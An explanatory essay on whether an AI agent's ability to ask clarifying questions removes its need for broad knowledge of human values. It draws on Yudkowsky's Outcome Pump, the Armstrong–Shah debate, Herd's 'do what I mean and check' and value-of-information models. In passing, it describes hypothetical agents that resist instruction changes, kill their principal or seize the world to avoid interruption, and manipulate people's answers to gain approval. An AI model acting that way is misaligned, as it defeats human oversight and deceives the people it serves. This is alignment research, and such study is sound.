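# Whether Asking People What They Want Removes an AI's Need for Broad Knowledge of Human Values

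## What is asking supposed to solve?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. This is difficult partly because people want far more than they state. Someone who gives a small task to an AI agent (a program that acts in the world, for instance by sending messages or editing files) also wants it to leave many other things alone, but rarely lists them. Some people conclude that an agent must know the full range of what humans care about before anyone can safely trust it with even a small task. Others commonly reply that the agent needs to know much less because it can ask people what they want.

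The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open the action, its object or its limits. OpenAI's remedy includes working out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and asking clarifying questions. An agent asks these before acting, to learn what the person wants or whether some consequence is acceptable. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, however, OpenAI expects agents to fill in details on their own rather than ask about every gap, while keeping real-world side effects under control.

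An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for and can consult. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, uses the word in nearly this sense, for "those whose instructions Claude should give weight to". It distinguishes principals from third parties, whose interests count but who give no orders. An agent can have several principals, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a common view that it should then serve their aggregate preferences. The problem here arises even with one principal, since one person usually cares about many other people.

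### Narrow and ambitious alignment

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, the researcher Paul Christiano describes two ends of a spectrum in how much of a person's values an agent must learn. At the ambitious end, the system learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough that it could keep pursuing Christiano's goals if he died tomorrow, and could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want if humanity disappeared. At the narrow end, it learns the subgoals a person is pursuing right now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without introducing new ones.

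The same contrast applies to alignment as to learning. A narrowly aligned agent safely serves limited aims like these, while an ambitiously aligned agent would pursue its principal's long-term preferences well even if nobody were left to instruct it.

People understandably prefer to build narrow learning systems, which look tractable and address problems engineers already have. Ambitious learning has to cover matters on which humans are unsure or inconsistent, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, as well as unfamiliar questions like population ethics. Christiano worries that a clever enough narrow system will make plans no human would have thought of, and that correcting small, recognizable errors will then not be enough. He still thinks the narrow approach goes further than it first appears to, partly because such systems can keep asking their users questions as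 circumstances change.

One of his examples already raises the problem. The condition "avoid inconveniencing anyone", added to a scheduling task, covers everyone the appointment affects and whatever they would mind, so it is broader than it sounds.

### The collapse argument

According to the collapse argument, narrow alignment turns into ambitious alignment because serving a narrow wish safely requires knowing the full range of human values. Its best-known source is the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk.

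Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine inside. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. If it is connected to a coin and the user specifies heads, the coin comes up heads. The user can also make a reset less likely the higher a future scores on some measure, and the device then tends to deliver a high-scoring future. The device has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English.

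Now the user's elderly mother is inside a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in after her. The user identifies her to the device with a photograph and sets the score to her distance from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building, which rapidly increases that distance. The device also has an Emergency Regret Button and steers away from futures in which the user presses it, but a flaming beam kills the user before they can. The button is a flawed way to object because it stays unpressed whether the user is content or dead.

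A user who patches the wish with exceptions has no natural place to stop. If the user forbids futures that scatter the building's materials over a large volume, the mother instead falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also rules out crumbling the walls until the building has no boundary, and waiting for a rescue worker to carry out her body after the fire. Each exception records one judgment that the user would make about one course of events, and the wish grows into a lookup table of all such judgments.

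The user wanted the mother to live, but would also prefer that she come out unburned, and that a fireman lead her out rather than a monster seize her. Her ties to family and friends matter too, so the user would not want her suddenly moved to a desert island. Saving her is worth the family dog's life, though it would be better to spare the dog. Yudkowsky goes on to cases where the answer is much less clear, such as sacrificing a convicted murderer or every copy of a piece by Bach to save her. He concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

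Laid out in order, the reasoning has five steps.

1. A wish names one feature of the world, such as the mother's distance from the building.
2. Many courses of events produce that feature, and a powerful device selects from far more of them than the wisher can imagine.
3. Those courses of events differ in other things the wisher cares about.
4. The wisher cannot tell in advance which of those things the selected course will damage, and so cannot list the right exceptions.
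5. A safe device must therefore judge every course of events by everything the wisher cares about, which is the standard that ambitious alignment sets.

The argument seems to depend on how widely the device searches. A human rescuer considers only a handful of plans, nearly all of them decent, and Yudkowsky exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". The missing values do much less harm when a weak agent picks ordinary plans.

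The last step also leaves open how precisely the device must know the wisher's values. An early commenter on the essay compared two ways of granting a wish for long life: 200 years with a 20% chance of a painful death, or 201 years with a 21% chance. A genie might well pick the wrong one, but the commenter would hardly mind. Turning the wisher into a fungal colony would be a disaster, but the right answer there is easy to work out. If mistakes in hard cases mostly do little harm, then a safe genie still needs broad value knowledge, a model of the many kinds of things people care about, but it doesn't need to know exactly how they would settle every conflict. In some hard cases, however, such as the murderer's life, a mistake would be serious.

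### The reply, and the counter to it

Unlike the Outcome Pump, an AI agent can hold a conversation. In its simplest form, the reply is that the agent does not need to know what the person values if it can ask. When it finds the plan with the gas main, it tells the person that the plan would kill the mother, and the person says no.

Asking improves on the patches. The wisher has to add a patch before the agent plans, and so must foresee what could go wrong. If the agent instead finds a plan and then asks about it, the wisher only has to react. If this works, step 4 is no longer convincing.

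The idea has a long history. In the forum thread *Is designing "consider the designer's ideals" in an AI difficult?*, one participant suggested training an AI to ask for clarification in ambiguous cases. Someone replied with a link to Yudkowsky's essay, summarizing it as saying that if you have to answer the AI's questions, you are doing something wrong. The retort was that you are doing something wrong if you *don't* have to answer them. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists a related safeguard, a preview in which the AI describes what it will do before doing it.

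In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd calls the proposal "do what I mean and check" and illustrates it with a good employee. When first asked to prepare a report, the employee repeats back which report it will be, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. When told to set up a European division, the employee brings possible plans to the boss before committing to one. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd adds that this arrangement tolerates mistakes better than having an agent act on its own picture of human values, because the principal can keep explaining and the agent can keep asking.

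The simplest form of the counterargument is that choosing what to ask already requires a model of what the person cares about. Any plan has an enormous number of consequences. Carrying the mother down the stairs, for example, will also leave footprints in the ash, warm the rescuer's coat and let the dog out. An agent with no idea which of these matter can only ask about all of them or pick some at random.

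Herd's employee doesn't have this problem because the employee already knows a good deal about what bosses want. When told to raise sales of one product, the employee avoids a strategy that would reduce sales of another, recognizing that the boss might not want that. The example makes asking look easy, but it relies on this prior knowledge. One commenter on Herd's later essay complained that following instructions in the way a person would want "sneaks the problems of value learning" back in.

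People are bad at answering open questions like "Is there anything I should avoid?", which an agent could ask without broad knowledge of human values. Askell and colleagues describe "background desiderata", standards that a user might not mention even when asked to spell out their final goals. Their example is a programmer who would hate to get the code back in a different programming language. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the rescue wish sounds safe because people never even consider the plans they would find most horrible, such as blowing up the burning building.

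The agent could also show the person the whole plan and let them judge it. Stuart Armstrong considered a version of this in *Tools versus agents* (2012), where an AI lists plans and humans choose among them. He pointed out that a real plan would look more like a list of emails to send and commands to type than like "kill all humans", so the person would depend on the AI's summary to know what any of it led to. Deciding what goes into the summary raises the same selection problem. Armstrong later debated the larger question with Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

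These arguments show that the agent needs some knowledge of human values before it can ask well, but not that it needs a whole morality. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* suggests that the amount may vary by degrees, using the example of an AI told to cure a patient's cancer. If the AI understands nothing about human wishes, the user must vet every side effect separately, and may have to veto plans that remove the cancer and kill the patient. An AI that has a general notion of human health and knows that users care about it will seal the cut blood vessels without prompting and need fewer rounds of questions. On this view, value knowledge and questions can partly replace each other, and the disagreement is about how much of one makes up for less of the other.

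### Three things "needing value knowledge" can mean

Some of the disagreement arises because an agent can "need" knowledge of human values in at least three senses, and asking may help with one but not another.

An AI's need for broad knowledge of human values can mean that its world model, its internal picture of how things are and what would follow from an action, has to contain facts about what people care about. The counterargument mainly concerns this sense, since an agent cannot pick out a consequence worth raising unless something in its model distinguishes it from the others. In the comments under Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry on systems that carry out limited orders, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much the model must contain. Christiano doubted that an agent could carry out instructions without predicting what its user would describe as a harm. Yudkowsky thought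 it plausibly much easier to build one that makes a burrito, keeps its side effects small and reports any large ones for checking, without predicting what people would think about the long-run effects of AI burrito-making.

The need for broad knowledge of human values can also mean that designers have to write the values down, or train them in, as the agent's goal. A system could predict perfectly that the explosion would horrify the user and set it off anyway, because its goal is distance. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that his essay is about what a system would have to want, not what it could predict. Asking might greatly reduce what designers have to build into the goal. Herd proposes making the agent's goal to do what its principal tells it, while knowledge of what people tend to mean by their words stays in the world model. Designers would then have to instil a disposition to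 check and to heed the answer. That looks like less to instil than a morality, though they would still have to get it right.

Finally, it can mean that the agent knows the person's values well enough to act on them without checking. This sense requires the most accuracy of the three. Arbital warns against dropping the check when an AI's guesses about what the user meant are right 99% of the time rather than 99.999999%. Over ten thousand decisions, the lower figure means about a hundred mistakes and the higher one almost certainly none. An agent that is right 99% of the time knows a lot about the person's values but still has good reason to ask, at least where a mistake would be serious. So asking could remove most of the need for the knowledge required to act unchecked, but only part of the need for value knowledge in the world model.

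An agent can use its world model for detection, which is noticing that a choice might matter to the principal, or for resolution, which is knowing which option the principal would prefer. Arbital lists the chance to query the user among the advantages of a task-directed system, but adds in brackets that this assumes successful detection, meaning that the system has identified the situation as ambiguous. An agent could see that its rescue plan endangers a convicted murderer, and that the wisher may well have a view about this, without knowing what that view is. It could then leave resolution to the wisher. The reply works only if such cases are common, and it fails wherever noticing the problem takes nearly as much knowledge of the person as solving it would.

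## How do defenders and critics of asking argue?

The fullest debate on whether asking can replace knowledge of human values took place in 2021, in two online essays by Stuart Armstrong and the comments beneath them. Armstrong developed his position in discussions with Rebecca Gorman. His main opponent was Rohin Shah, who thought an AI could consult people about hard cases much as a good assistant does. They disagreed partly about how much an agent must know and partly about what goals it must have, two questions that are easy to confuse.

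### Which effects count as large?

Armstrong started from Yudkowsky's proposed test for a safe and powerful AI, which is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Some researchers hope to build an AI that can pass this test first and point it at human values afterwards. Armstrong thought this order would not work. An AI that can copy a strawberry will inevitably affect the world, so its designers will want it to avoid dangerous or large effects. But he argued that human values define what counts as "dangerous" or "large".

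Suppose the AI's work slightly unbalances the Earth, so that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years. Killing every human would displace far less mass than that, so an AI that minimized displaced mass might kill everyone to correct the orbits. People are indifferent to many enormous physical changes but care intensely about some tiny ones, such as changes in who owns what.

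One commenter doubted that people are indifferent to things like the weather, and suggested they might leave it to luck only because they can't control it. If an AI could knock an apple off a table by running a fan, and foresaw that the fan would also steer a hurricane, people would want it to take the hurricane into account. Armstrong answered that people would still hardly mind a change that kept the weather's general pattern, such as the same weather arriving six days late. In the commenter's example, though, the AI's job is harder than a human's, because an agent with better foresight has to make choices about things that people leave to chance.

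Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a more hopeful possibility. "Big impact" may be a simpler idea than "bad impact", which is complicated and depends on many human values. An agent that checked every big impact with its user would then catch the big, bad ones without knowing in advance which were bad. Armstrong's orbits are a serious problem for an agent that tries to minimize some physical measure of impact. They matter less if the agent only uses the measure to decide when to ask, since asking about orbits wastes the user's time but doesn't kill anyone. Yudkowsky accepted that some checks would be needless.

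Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI would contain some information about human values, but he called this "a very weak conclusion". He wrote that a superintelligent AI would have such information anyway, since even GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had plenty. He saw no reason to also build in all of human values, including people's verdicts on exotic philosophical cases. So far, the two men disagreed only about how much knowledge of human values an AI needs.

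### Shah's assistant

Armstrong then raised a hard case. He asked what an AI should do when it knows that its actions will lead to the deployment of one advanced AI design rather than another, and either design would push the world into an unprecedented situation.

Shah thought it should do what a well-motivated personal assistant would do:

1. Tell the person about the two options, give them true and useful information about the consequences of each, and ask which they want.
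2. If the agent can predict all the person's responses, and the final answer depends on something like the order of the questions, ask how they would like it to draw out their views or help them reflect.
3. If questions about how to ask don't settle the matter either, pick an option at random or take an average.
4. If there is no time to ask, make a best guess about which option the person would prefer, and take it.

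Random choice keeps the second step from going on forever. The agent can average quantities such as budgets but not two AI designs, so it would presumably have to choose between designs at random. The last step requires the most knowledge, because the agent acts on its own understanding of the person with nobody to correct it. Shah assumed this would be rare.

He also thought that any scenario in which a very competent AI fails because it doesn't understand all of human values is unlikely to come up, can be solved by deferring to the human, or doesn't matter very much. He later added that laws and social norms could deal with some of these scenarios. A convincing counterexample therefore has to be likely and important, and the person's answer has to be of little use. Armstrong's two AI designs may come close, because the stakes are enormous and the person may have no settled view, in which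 case a coin toss is hard to accept.

In the same discussion, alignment researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a more cautious agent that acts only when some option looks clearly acceptable and otherwise does nothing. Faced with the trolley problem, where people die whichever option is chosen, it would leave the decision to its supervisor. Such an agent might never act, so Byrnes would also motivate it to look for evidence that a doubtful plan is acceptable, probably by asking. It would be unsuitable for driving a car or running an electric grid, where doing nothing is dangerous.

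Armstrong replied that an AI able to judge the acceptable tradeoffs in making a cup of tea would already have so much of human preferences that "it may as well be fully aligned anyway". Byrnes disagreed, arguing that making an AI follow ordinary social norms takes much less work than giving it one person's preferences with all their idiosyncrasies and edge cases.

### Six centimetres and a cat

Armstrong gave a longer answer in December 2021, in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* Value extrapolation is his term for extending people's values to new situations where it is unclear what their existing ideas imply. He called Shah's approach potentially powerful and compared it to a scaled-up version of informed consent, but thought it was safe only if the agent was already well-motivated.

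Armstrong argued that a malevolent superintelligence that had to follow Shah's procedure would use all its ingenuity to get around the procedure's purpose. An AI that wanted only to follow the procedure would be dangerous too, because it might fill the universe with "pseudo-humans" who gave it feedback forever. More knowledge wouldn't answer this objection, which is about motivation. Shah had specified a well-motivated assistant from the start, so Armstrong was mainly arguing that the phrase "well-motivated" hides most of the difficulty, rather than refuting him.

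Armstrong then supposed that the agent does mean well, but it still has to decide when to ask. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless formality, but if a cat is trapped between the machine and the wall, the question is vitally important. Since the movement is the same in both cases, an agent can only tell them apart if it notices the cat and knows that people would mind the cat being hurt.

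The example doesn't show that the agent needs to know nearly all human values, since almost everyone knows that people don't want cats crushed. And an agent that knows this hardly needs to ask, because it can stay where it is. Asking would help more if the agent had to either hurt the cat or break something its owner treasured. The agent could then tell from common knowledge that the choice mattered, but it would need the owner to say which loss was worse.

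Armstrong also wanted the agent to word its questions to bring out people's genuine preferences, and to notice when those preferences are ambiguous enough that it should ask how to ask. It should word those further questions so that the answers come close to what an idealized version of the person would say. He looked for a rule that could do some of this without mentioning values, such as asking how to ask whenever the agent could steer the person to any answer. But a very persuasive agent might always have that power, and would then ask how to ask about every six-centimetre movement. Armstrong concluded that all these tasks are much easier for an AI that knows people's extrapolated preferences, and that it isn't clear an AI can do them otherwise.

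An agent that wants permission to carry out a plan also has a reason to word its question so that the person says yes. Byrnes suggested preventing the agent's ordinary motives from shaping the wording. The agent might decide only when to send a question. The question itself would be a dump of the agent's internal data, which a human would inspect with tools for reading what an AI system is representing. This makes persuasion harder, but the human then has to make sense of the data.

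Byrnes later took up the wider problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, which is about possible future AI with brain-like motivations, not language models. Shah's first step requires the agent to inform people without manipulating them. Byrnes could find no principled way to distinguish good counsel from manipulation, because people's goals are partly unsettled and even true information can change them. Byrnes also sees a problem with the proposal that the AI shouldn't care what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks an AI can't explain something new and counterintuitive unless it cares whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.

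Byrnes also considers having the AI learn which kinds of influence people regard as good and which as bad. Knowledge of human values would then be part of being well-motivated, so Armstrong's two objections would merge on this point. Byrnes isn't satisfied with this option either, because an AI could gradually shift the human judgments it is supposed to learn from.

### Alice and the alien

Shah replied to Armstrong that people already meet these demands. One person, Alice, can help another, Bob, and can judge when to consult him, without knowing his extrapolated preferences. Shah thought she could even help an alien, though she would certainly make mistakes, probably not catastrophic ones. He made an exception for an alien with very strange values, such as one who thinks the worst possible universe is any in which somebody says a particular word. Alice might accidentally say that word, but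 human values don't seem to be structured like that.

Armstrong argued that Alice could not help an alien that was different enough from humans. He said she would need a theory of its mind, a set of assumptions about how its words and behaviour relate to what it wants. Without one, she would project human assumptions onto its words. Shah agreed that she would need the theory, but said she should start by learning it and be very conservative until she had. He found it surprising that a very intelligent Alice might be unable to learn it.

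Armstrong developed his answer in a story that reverses the roles. An alien visitor trying to understand humans finds that they say different things in public, when they are emotional, than they say calmly in private. Among her own kind, roughly speaking, the emotional public statements are the sincere ones, so she assumes the same of humans. People who notice the mistake take her aside and calmly explain it. She discounts this because it is calm and private, and she may even agree with them out of politeness. They then try to correct her in public with a display of emotion, but it is forced, and she discounts that too. Asking more questions won't help her, because she interprets every answer using the assumption that needs correcting.

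One commenter was surprised that the alien was so sure of her theory, and would have expected anyone in her position to be too uncertain to act. Another thought that designers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad anyway, and that the AI would presumably learn from these which kind of statement to trust. Armstrong left open whether an AI would need only a few key assumptions or many subtle ones. His story shows how asking can fail even when the agent means well and asks about the right things, but not how likely such a failure is.

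Much depends on whether an agent that misreads people tends to make small mistakes or disastrous ones. Christiano and Yudkowsky had already argued about this under Arbital's entry on task-directed AI. Christiano imagined an AI that consults its user only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the user would have said. He expected its errors to be mostly harmless, because predicting that users won't give orders that lead to their own deaths doesn't require a subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky worried that an AI searching hard enough for plans the user would approve may correctly predict approval for a plan that kills the user, because the user would approve it by mistake. Asking has the same problem, since a real user could make that mistake too.

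By the end of the second essay, Armstrong's position was closer to Shah's than the argument over the cup of tea suggests. He wrote that everyone in the debate agreed an AI can be aligned without knowing all of human values, as long as it has enough "structural assumptions" to work out the values it needs when it needs them. Shah thought a well-designed system of human feedback could supply those assumptions, whereas Armstrong thought feedback works best when the AI is already well aligned. Armstrong was also interested in combining feedback with other methods of learning values. Those methods might make an AI well-motivated enough to ask safely, and the answers would then improve its knowledge of values and its later questions.

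### When the principal's answer is the weak point

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2021 discussion, raised cases in which asking could still go badly even if the AI knew a lot and meant well. In one, a friend sends the user a new moral argument that bears on a decision. The user's AI suspects that a hostile AI has compromised the friend, and doesn't know whether the message is safe to show. Shah would have the AI explain its worry, make sure the user understands the risk, and follow the user's decision. Dai replied that incautious people would then be manipulated, while cautious ones would be cut off from philosophical discussion with everyone else. Shah hoped an AI could at least point to counterarguments, but Dai thought these might be just as manipulative.

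In another case, a user asks for help in becoming more faithful to a religion or a cause. Shah thought the AI might warn the user about the risks and then help, since it wouldn't be terrible if a few people locked in bad values. Dai expected that many people would, because groups reward displays of loyalty with status. The AI knows exactly what the user has asked for, but the user may be wrong, or may be giving up the chance to find out whether they are.

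Dai also imagined many AIs merging to gain an advantage, each contributing a precise statement of its principal's values. People who couldn't supply one would fall behind. Shah admitted this would be "pretty rough" if it required a complete ranking of possible histories of the universe, but he expected AIs to find other ways to cooperate, perhaps by giving each person points to spend on influencing particular decisions.

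Shah then narrowed his original claim, saying he had meant failures in which the AI doesn't know what the person wants. One example is an AI that injects someone with heroin because they will then want more of it. Another is an AI that can't tell whether someone would rather explore space or stay on Earth, guesses Earth, and makes the choice irreversible. He thought most of Dai's cases were different. Someone who receives a threat, for example, knows that they don't want it carried out but doesn't know how to respond.

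Dai answered that uncertainty about values makes people easier to threaten. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to create a vast number of suffering simulated people. A victim who is sure that enough happiness elsewhere could outweigh that suffering might refuse to pay and spend the money on creating happy people instead, but one who is unsure has more reason to give in. Shah accepted that full knowledge of human values could prevent serious harm in this way, while an AI merely trying to do what its principal wants would not.

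They still disagreed about how much such cases matter. Shah estimated that the existential risk from failing to make AIs try to do what people want was roughly 100 times the risk from AI persuasion, though he called his numbers "very fake". Dai put the ratio between one and five. If Dai is closer to the truth, an agent that asks well and does as it is told still leaves much of the risk in place.

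### Do what I mean and check

An agent built on Herd's "do what I mean and check" follows instructions rather than pursuing whatever it thinks its principal wants. Herd's ideal employee might be quite certain that the boss wants a holiday, but still wouldn't arrange a month's cover without asking, because the boss would probably dislike having somebody else make the decision. So an agent can have a good reason to ask even when it already knows the answer, because asking leaves the choice with the principal.

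The agent must also care about instructions it hasn't received yet, or it might spend the whole budget before the boss could change the plan. Herd saw that an agent could take this goal to dangerous extremes. It might kill its principal after the first instruction so that nobody could interrupt it, or take over the world so that it could carry out any future order. Like Armstrong's AI with its pseudo-humans, it would satisfy the wording of its goal but defeat its purpose.

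Herd's 2025 essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, lists four problems, and none of them is mainly about ignorance of human values.

- An agent whose training rewards it for completing its latest instruction has a reason to resist any change to that instruction. Someone who tells it to fetch coffee and then changes their mind is getting in its way. Herd's tentative solution is to rank its standing orders, with shutting down on command first, staying open to new instructions second and the current task third. He admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack".
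- The agent has to know who its principal is, and what to do if that person dies or an impostor gives it orders. Herd thought that jailbreaking, which means using cleverly written prompts to make a model ignore its restrictions, might sink the whole approach.
- Principals may give foolish or malicious orders, and the danger grows as more people control powerful AIs.
- Developers train models to refuse harmful requests as well as to follow instructions. An agent that can remember its conclusions about what its goals mean may settle the conflicts between them in ways that nobody predicted.

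Some commenters thought Herd's approach would need more value knowledge than he suggested. One argued that an agent must understand human values and apply them well to refuse harmful orders sensibly, because it has to weigh the orders' effects on other people. Herd agreed that the agent would need a pretty good grasp of those values, but he hadn't thought of this as value alignment because he expected developers to give instructions priority over the model's own moral judgment.

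Another commenter argued that perfect instruction-following may amount to value alignment. People want an agent to do what they mean, which depends on their values. If an agent understood those values perfectly and had the right motivation to act on them, it would in effect share them. A third participant replied that there is more than one reasonable way to interpret a person. Someone who keeps failing to give up smoking may really want to quit, so that each cigarette is a mistake, or may really want to smoke and only try to quit because of social pressure. An agent has to settle such conflicts, and some ways of doing so look more like following instructions than others.

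Herd accepted that there is a continuum between simple instruction-following and full alignment with the principal's values. He thought an agent could stop well short of full alignment because it can keep asking. The commenter's equivalence holds only for perfect understanding, so it doesn't show how much understanding an agent needs if it can ask.

Herd's defence still relies on the agent's judgment of when it needs clarification. He suggests that the principal could give it a standing instruction to "check carefully about what I meant before doing anything I might hate". To obey, the agent has to recognize what the principal might hate, which takes the same kind of knowledge as noticing that the cat matters. Arbital lists querying the user as an unsolved subproblem of building a task-limited AI and names two difficulties: prioritizing what to ask about and not manipulating the user. A well-meaning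 agent could avoid deliberate manipulation and still ask about the wrong things.

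## What must an agent know to see that a question is worth asking?

Decision theorists have a standard method for working out whether a question is worth asking. Before asking, the agent estimates how much an answer would improve its choice. This estimate depends on what the agent already believes about its principal, so the method shows which beliefs an agent needs in order to ask and how accurate they must be.

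### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* explains the idea with the example of a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. The company could pay a spy to reveal the lowest rival bid. It could then bid just below that figure, or stay out if the rival's price wouldn't cover its own costs. Without the spy, it has to choose a bid without knowing the rival's. The most it should pay the spy is its expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it, where expected profit is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

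An agent can treat a clarifying question the same way, with its principal in place of the spy. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use this rule:

> Net value of asking = expected value of the best act after the answer − value of the best act now − cost of asking

The value of information is the first term minus the second, which is the improvement the agent expects from hearing the answer before it acts. In symbols:

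> V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)
>
> Net value of a question = Σ p(y) · V(b after y) − V(b) − c

Here θ stands for something the principal may want, b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) for how good act a would be if she wanted θ. The agent averages U over everything she may want, and V(b) is the average for the best act. For each answer y she might give, the agent works out how it would revise its beliefs and finds the best act again. It weights each result by p(y), its estimate of how likely that answer is. The term c accounts for her time and effort. If the agent has several questions in mind, it asks the one with the highest net value, and it acts without asking if none is above zero.

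### The box of letters

Suppose an assistant is clearing out a storage room and finds a box of old letters. Discarding them is a loss of 100 for the owner if she cares about them and no loss otherwise. Keeping them is a loss of 5 either way, because the box takes up space she wanted, and asking is a loss of 1. The assistant estimates a 10% chance that she cares.

| Choice | Cost if she cares (10%) | Cost if she doesn't (90%) | Expected cost |
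|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Keep | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 | 1.5 |

Without asking, the assistant does best to keep the letters, which carries a loss of 5. If it asks, it will keep them only in the one case in ten where she wants them, so the expected loss falls to 0.5. The answer is therefore worth 4.5, and subtracting the loss of 1 from asking leaves a net value of 3.5.

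The assistant asks even though it is 90% sure that she doesn't care. A simpler agent, which asked only when it was less than 80% sure of what its principal wanted, would throw the letters away. Dong and colleagues tested their rule against confidence thresholds and fixed numbers of questions in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A threshold that suits one task may work badly for another, because confidence doesn't measure how bad a mistake would be.

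The assistant's estimates can be quite inaccurate without changing its decision. Asking beats discarding when the chance that she cares is above 1/95 (about 1.05%), and it beats keeping when that chance is below 80%, so the assistant should ask anywhere in between. Its estimate of the loss can also be far off. If there is a 10% chance that she cares, asking is the best choice for any loss above 15.

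Some errors do change the decision. If the assistant assigns zero probability to her caring, discarding seems harmless, so the assistant never asks. A larger loss wouldn't change this, because any loss multiplied by zero is zero.

The assistant might instead keep the 10% chance but put the loss at 10 rather than 100, perhaps because it thinks of old letters as being like old magazines. Discarding then seems to have an expected loss of 1, and asking 1.5, so it throws the letters out without asking. By the owner's figures, the expected loss from doing so is 10. With the loss set at 10, the assistant would ask only if it thought the chance was above 20%.

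So the assistant needs a rough sense of what could matter to the owner and how much, but it doesn't need to know whether she wants these particular letters. Knowing that people sometimes treasure old letters and can't replace them would be enough. Armstrong's machine needed the same kind of broad knowledge of human values to ask about the cat.

The assistant also needs some idea of what doesn't matter. Suppose it gives each of 300 objects in the room a 2% chance of being worth 100 to her. By that estimate, it should ask about every one, and the questions would cause a total loss of 300. If the real chance is one in 10,000 for each object, throwing everything out without asking would have had an expected loss of 3.

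The possible loss also depends on whether the owner could undo a mistake. If getting the letters back from the bin meant a loss of only 3, the expected loss from discarding them would be 0.3. That is less than the loss of 1 from asking, so the question would no longer be worthwhile. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method in which a language-model assistant compares the value of asking first with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected.

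In tests of REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, another language model played the user. When the assistant's answer was final, a small model using REVOIR asked two to six questions per conversation, depending on how many words the user was willing to read and write. When the user could correct the answer, the model needed only two to four questions and corrections combined, and its answers were about as good. This reduction depends on the user noticing the mistake, and a wrong answer on a screen is easier to notice than a box missing from a storage room.

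### Answers that would change nothing

An agent can be very unsure what its principal wants and still have no reason to ask. Suppose the assistant finds a box of family photographs and thinks the owner wants them either for herself or for her daughter. It should keep them in both cases, so asking would incur a penalty of 1 without changing what it does with the box.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a general proof that asking improves the expected result only if at least one possible answer would lead the agent to choose a better act. Averaged over the possible answers, an agent's beliefs after asking must equal its present ones, since otherwise it would already have reason to revise them. So if the agent would do the same thing whatever it heard, it expects the same result from asking as from acting now. Leaving aside the time, money or effort of asking, an answer can't make things worse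 on average, because the agent could always ignore it.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that has this kind of harmless uncertainty at the start of a task. The robot is helping a person build one of two shapes out of blocks, but doesn't know which. After the person places the first block, the robot can put one on top of it or beside it. Both shapes have blocks in both positions, so either move is fine whatever the robot believes. Its uncertainty matters only later, when the right move depends on which shape the person wants, so a question that is worthless on the first turn may be valuable on the second.

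A question can also be useful because it leads to better questions. The answer to "Did any of this belong to your mother?" might not settle what to do with any of the boxes, but it could help the assistant choose which boxes to ask about. REVOIR would tend to undervalue such a question, because it estimates a question's value as if the agent will act as soon as it hears the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call this estimate "myopic" and hope to extend it to several steps.

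The usual alternative is to ask whatever would most reduce the agent's uncertainty. An example from *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can favour the wrong questions. A user requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what kind of wood the table is made of, and either answer would settle something the user left open. If the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more, but an agent that only tries to reduce its uncertainty has no reason to take this into account.

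Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this difference by building a version of their agent that tried to reduce uncertainty instead of improving its final answer. It asked as many as nine questions per conversation, but its answers never scored above 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original agent, REVOIR, used the same small model and reached 0.55 with fewer than six questions. Its answers were only slightly better, and the main benefit was that it asked users fewer questions.

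The same reasoning can also lead an agent not to ask when it should. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that the owner wants the room empty by tonight or by the weekend. In either case, throwing out the letters is the best choice. The assistant calculates, correctly given its beliefs, that asking about them is worth nothing, because it never considered that she might want to keep them.

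### Who supplies the possible goals?

The formula requires a list of things the principal may want, and most researchers have supplied that list themselves, often in assistance games. In these formal models, a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the goal that the reward depends on. The assistant starts with a set of possible goals and a probability for each, then revises the probabilities as it watches what the human does.

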